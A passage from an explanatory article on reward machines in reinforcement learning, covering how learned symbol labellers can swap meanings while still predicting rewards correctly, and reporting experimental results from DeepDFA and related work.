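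This works only if the reward is informative. If the agent earns a reward only for completing the task, the labeller learns almost nothing from a failed episode. From a successful one, it learns that the last square was a pickaxe, a door or lava, but not which, and nothing about the squares before it. Umili and colleagues therefore reward the agent according to how many transitions remain, which divides the task's eight machine states into four groups.

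This weakens the claim that the labeller needs no labels. In the simulator, the true labels determine how many transitions remain. Outside the simulator, a person or a device would have to detect each completed stage, but would not have to identify which item the agent had found.

### A labeller with the wrong meanings

A labeller can predict every reward correctly and still mislabel events. Umili and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning a renaming of the symbols that leaves the machine's output unchanged on all the data.

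In an example office with a coffee station and a mail room, a labeller already recognises every other square. It can label each of the two places either *coffee* or *mail*, so there are four possible labellers. The table shows which of them predict the right reward in every episode for three tasks that give a reward of 1 on completion.

| Name for the coffee station | Name for the mail room | "Coffee and mail, in either order" | "Coffee, then mail" | "Coffee or mail" |
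| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *coffee* | *mail* | fits | fits | fits |
| *mail* | *coffee* | fits | does not fit | fits |
| *coffee* | *coffee* | does not fit | does not fit | fits |
| *mail* | *mail* | does not fit | does not fit | fits |

When an agent in the first task visits the coffee station and then the mail room, the swapped labeller reports *mail* and then *coffee*, and the machine still correctly predicts a reward of 1 after the second visit. The same happens in the opposite order, and an episode with only one of the two visits earns 0 with either labelling. More training data from this task cannot reveal the swap, because the task treats the two symbols alike. In "coffee, then mail", a single successful episode reveals it, because the swapped labels give the trace {*mail*}, {*coffee*}, for which the machine predicts a reward of 0 instead of 1.

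While the agent stays on the first task, it performs as well with the swapped names as it would with the right ones. After it collects the coffee, the machine state is "has mail", but the agent still learns to go to the mail room from that state.

The swapped labels cause problems when someone reuses the labeller. If the next machine rewards "coffee, then the office" and these labels determine the reward, the agent learns to deliver mail. The record of machine states would also mislead anyone who reads it. The error is similar to a designer choosing a bad proxy for *coffee*, but it comes from the training procedure, and the agent's success on the original task does not reveal it.

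With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to rename them. For the task of visiting the pickaxe, door and lava in any order, 24 of these always fit. The three items can swap names in six ways, and the gem and the empty square, which don't affect the task, can each take either of their two names, giving 6 × 4 = 24. Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds all such renamings about a thousand times faster than checking each one. Their first group of tasks, which involved visiting items in any order or in sequence, had an average of 27 renamings that fit, including the correct one. The second group added items to avoid and had an average of 6, because a forbidden item is no longer interchangeable with the others.

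Training one labeller on several tasks should rule out more incorrect labellings, since the labeller has to fit every task. For example, "coffee and mail, in either order" lets the labeller swap the two labels, but adding the task "coffee, then mail" would rule out that swap. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies Umili and colleagues' method to many tasks and reports that this also eases the problem with sparse rewards.

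### How well agents do with learned labels

In the 2024 experiments, agents that learned their own labels earned almost as much reward as agents given the correct labels, especially when they saw coordinates instead of images. Recurrent networks without a reward machine usually did much worse. The experiments measured reward, which a harmless swap of labels would not lower, so the results can't show how often the labels had the right meaning.

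In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) repeated the comparison with ten runs per method and added sparse rewards. All the methods did worse with sparse rewards. On the tasks without forbidden items, agents with correct labels reached about 70 to 80 out of a possible 100 before their scores declined. Agents that learned their labels did less well, and only slightly better than recurrent networks.

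On the tasks with forbidden items, both kinds of agent scored near zero by the end because they learned to avoid those items but did not complete the rest of the task. A forbidden item is easy to identify because it brings an immediate penalty. Even with correct labels, the agents rarely completed the sequence by chance, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of exploration as much as the quality of the labels.

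*DeepDFA* also warns against combining a changing labeller with stored experience, because an algorithm that reuses old steps would reuse the beliefs computed when the labeller was worse. It gives the same warning about counterfactual updates (CRM) when the labels are unreliable. All these experiments used an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, so the size of either effect is unknown.

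### Real cameras and robots

*DeepDFA*, by Umili and colleagues, reports the only test here that uses footage of real people, though the test involves no agent. The task was to recognise whether two people in CAVIAR, a set of staged surveillance videos, were meeting, moving together or doing neither. A network labelled each person as inactive, active, walking or running, and a three-state automaton converted those labels into the longer events. The training data named only the longer events, so the network had to learn the short ones without labels for them.

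The best average F1 score on the test videos was 0.85, the same as for NeSyA, an earlier method that also uses an automaton. A transformer without an automaton scored 0.78. The advantage over the transformer is uncertain because there were only three test videos and scores varied by more than 0.1 between runs. The F1 score was also calculated for the longer events, which could be right even if some of the short labels were wrong, as with coffee and mail.

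Researchers have also applied reward machines to robotics, as in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) and, for four-legged walking, DeFazio and Zhang's *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies using Logical Rules* (2021). But the label accuracies given above for cars, robot arms and rooms all come from simulators, where the true label is always available. Measuring accuracy on a working robot would require someone to annotate its recordings, and to do so again whenever the lighting, the camera or the robot's behaviour changed the labeller's input.
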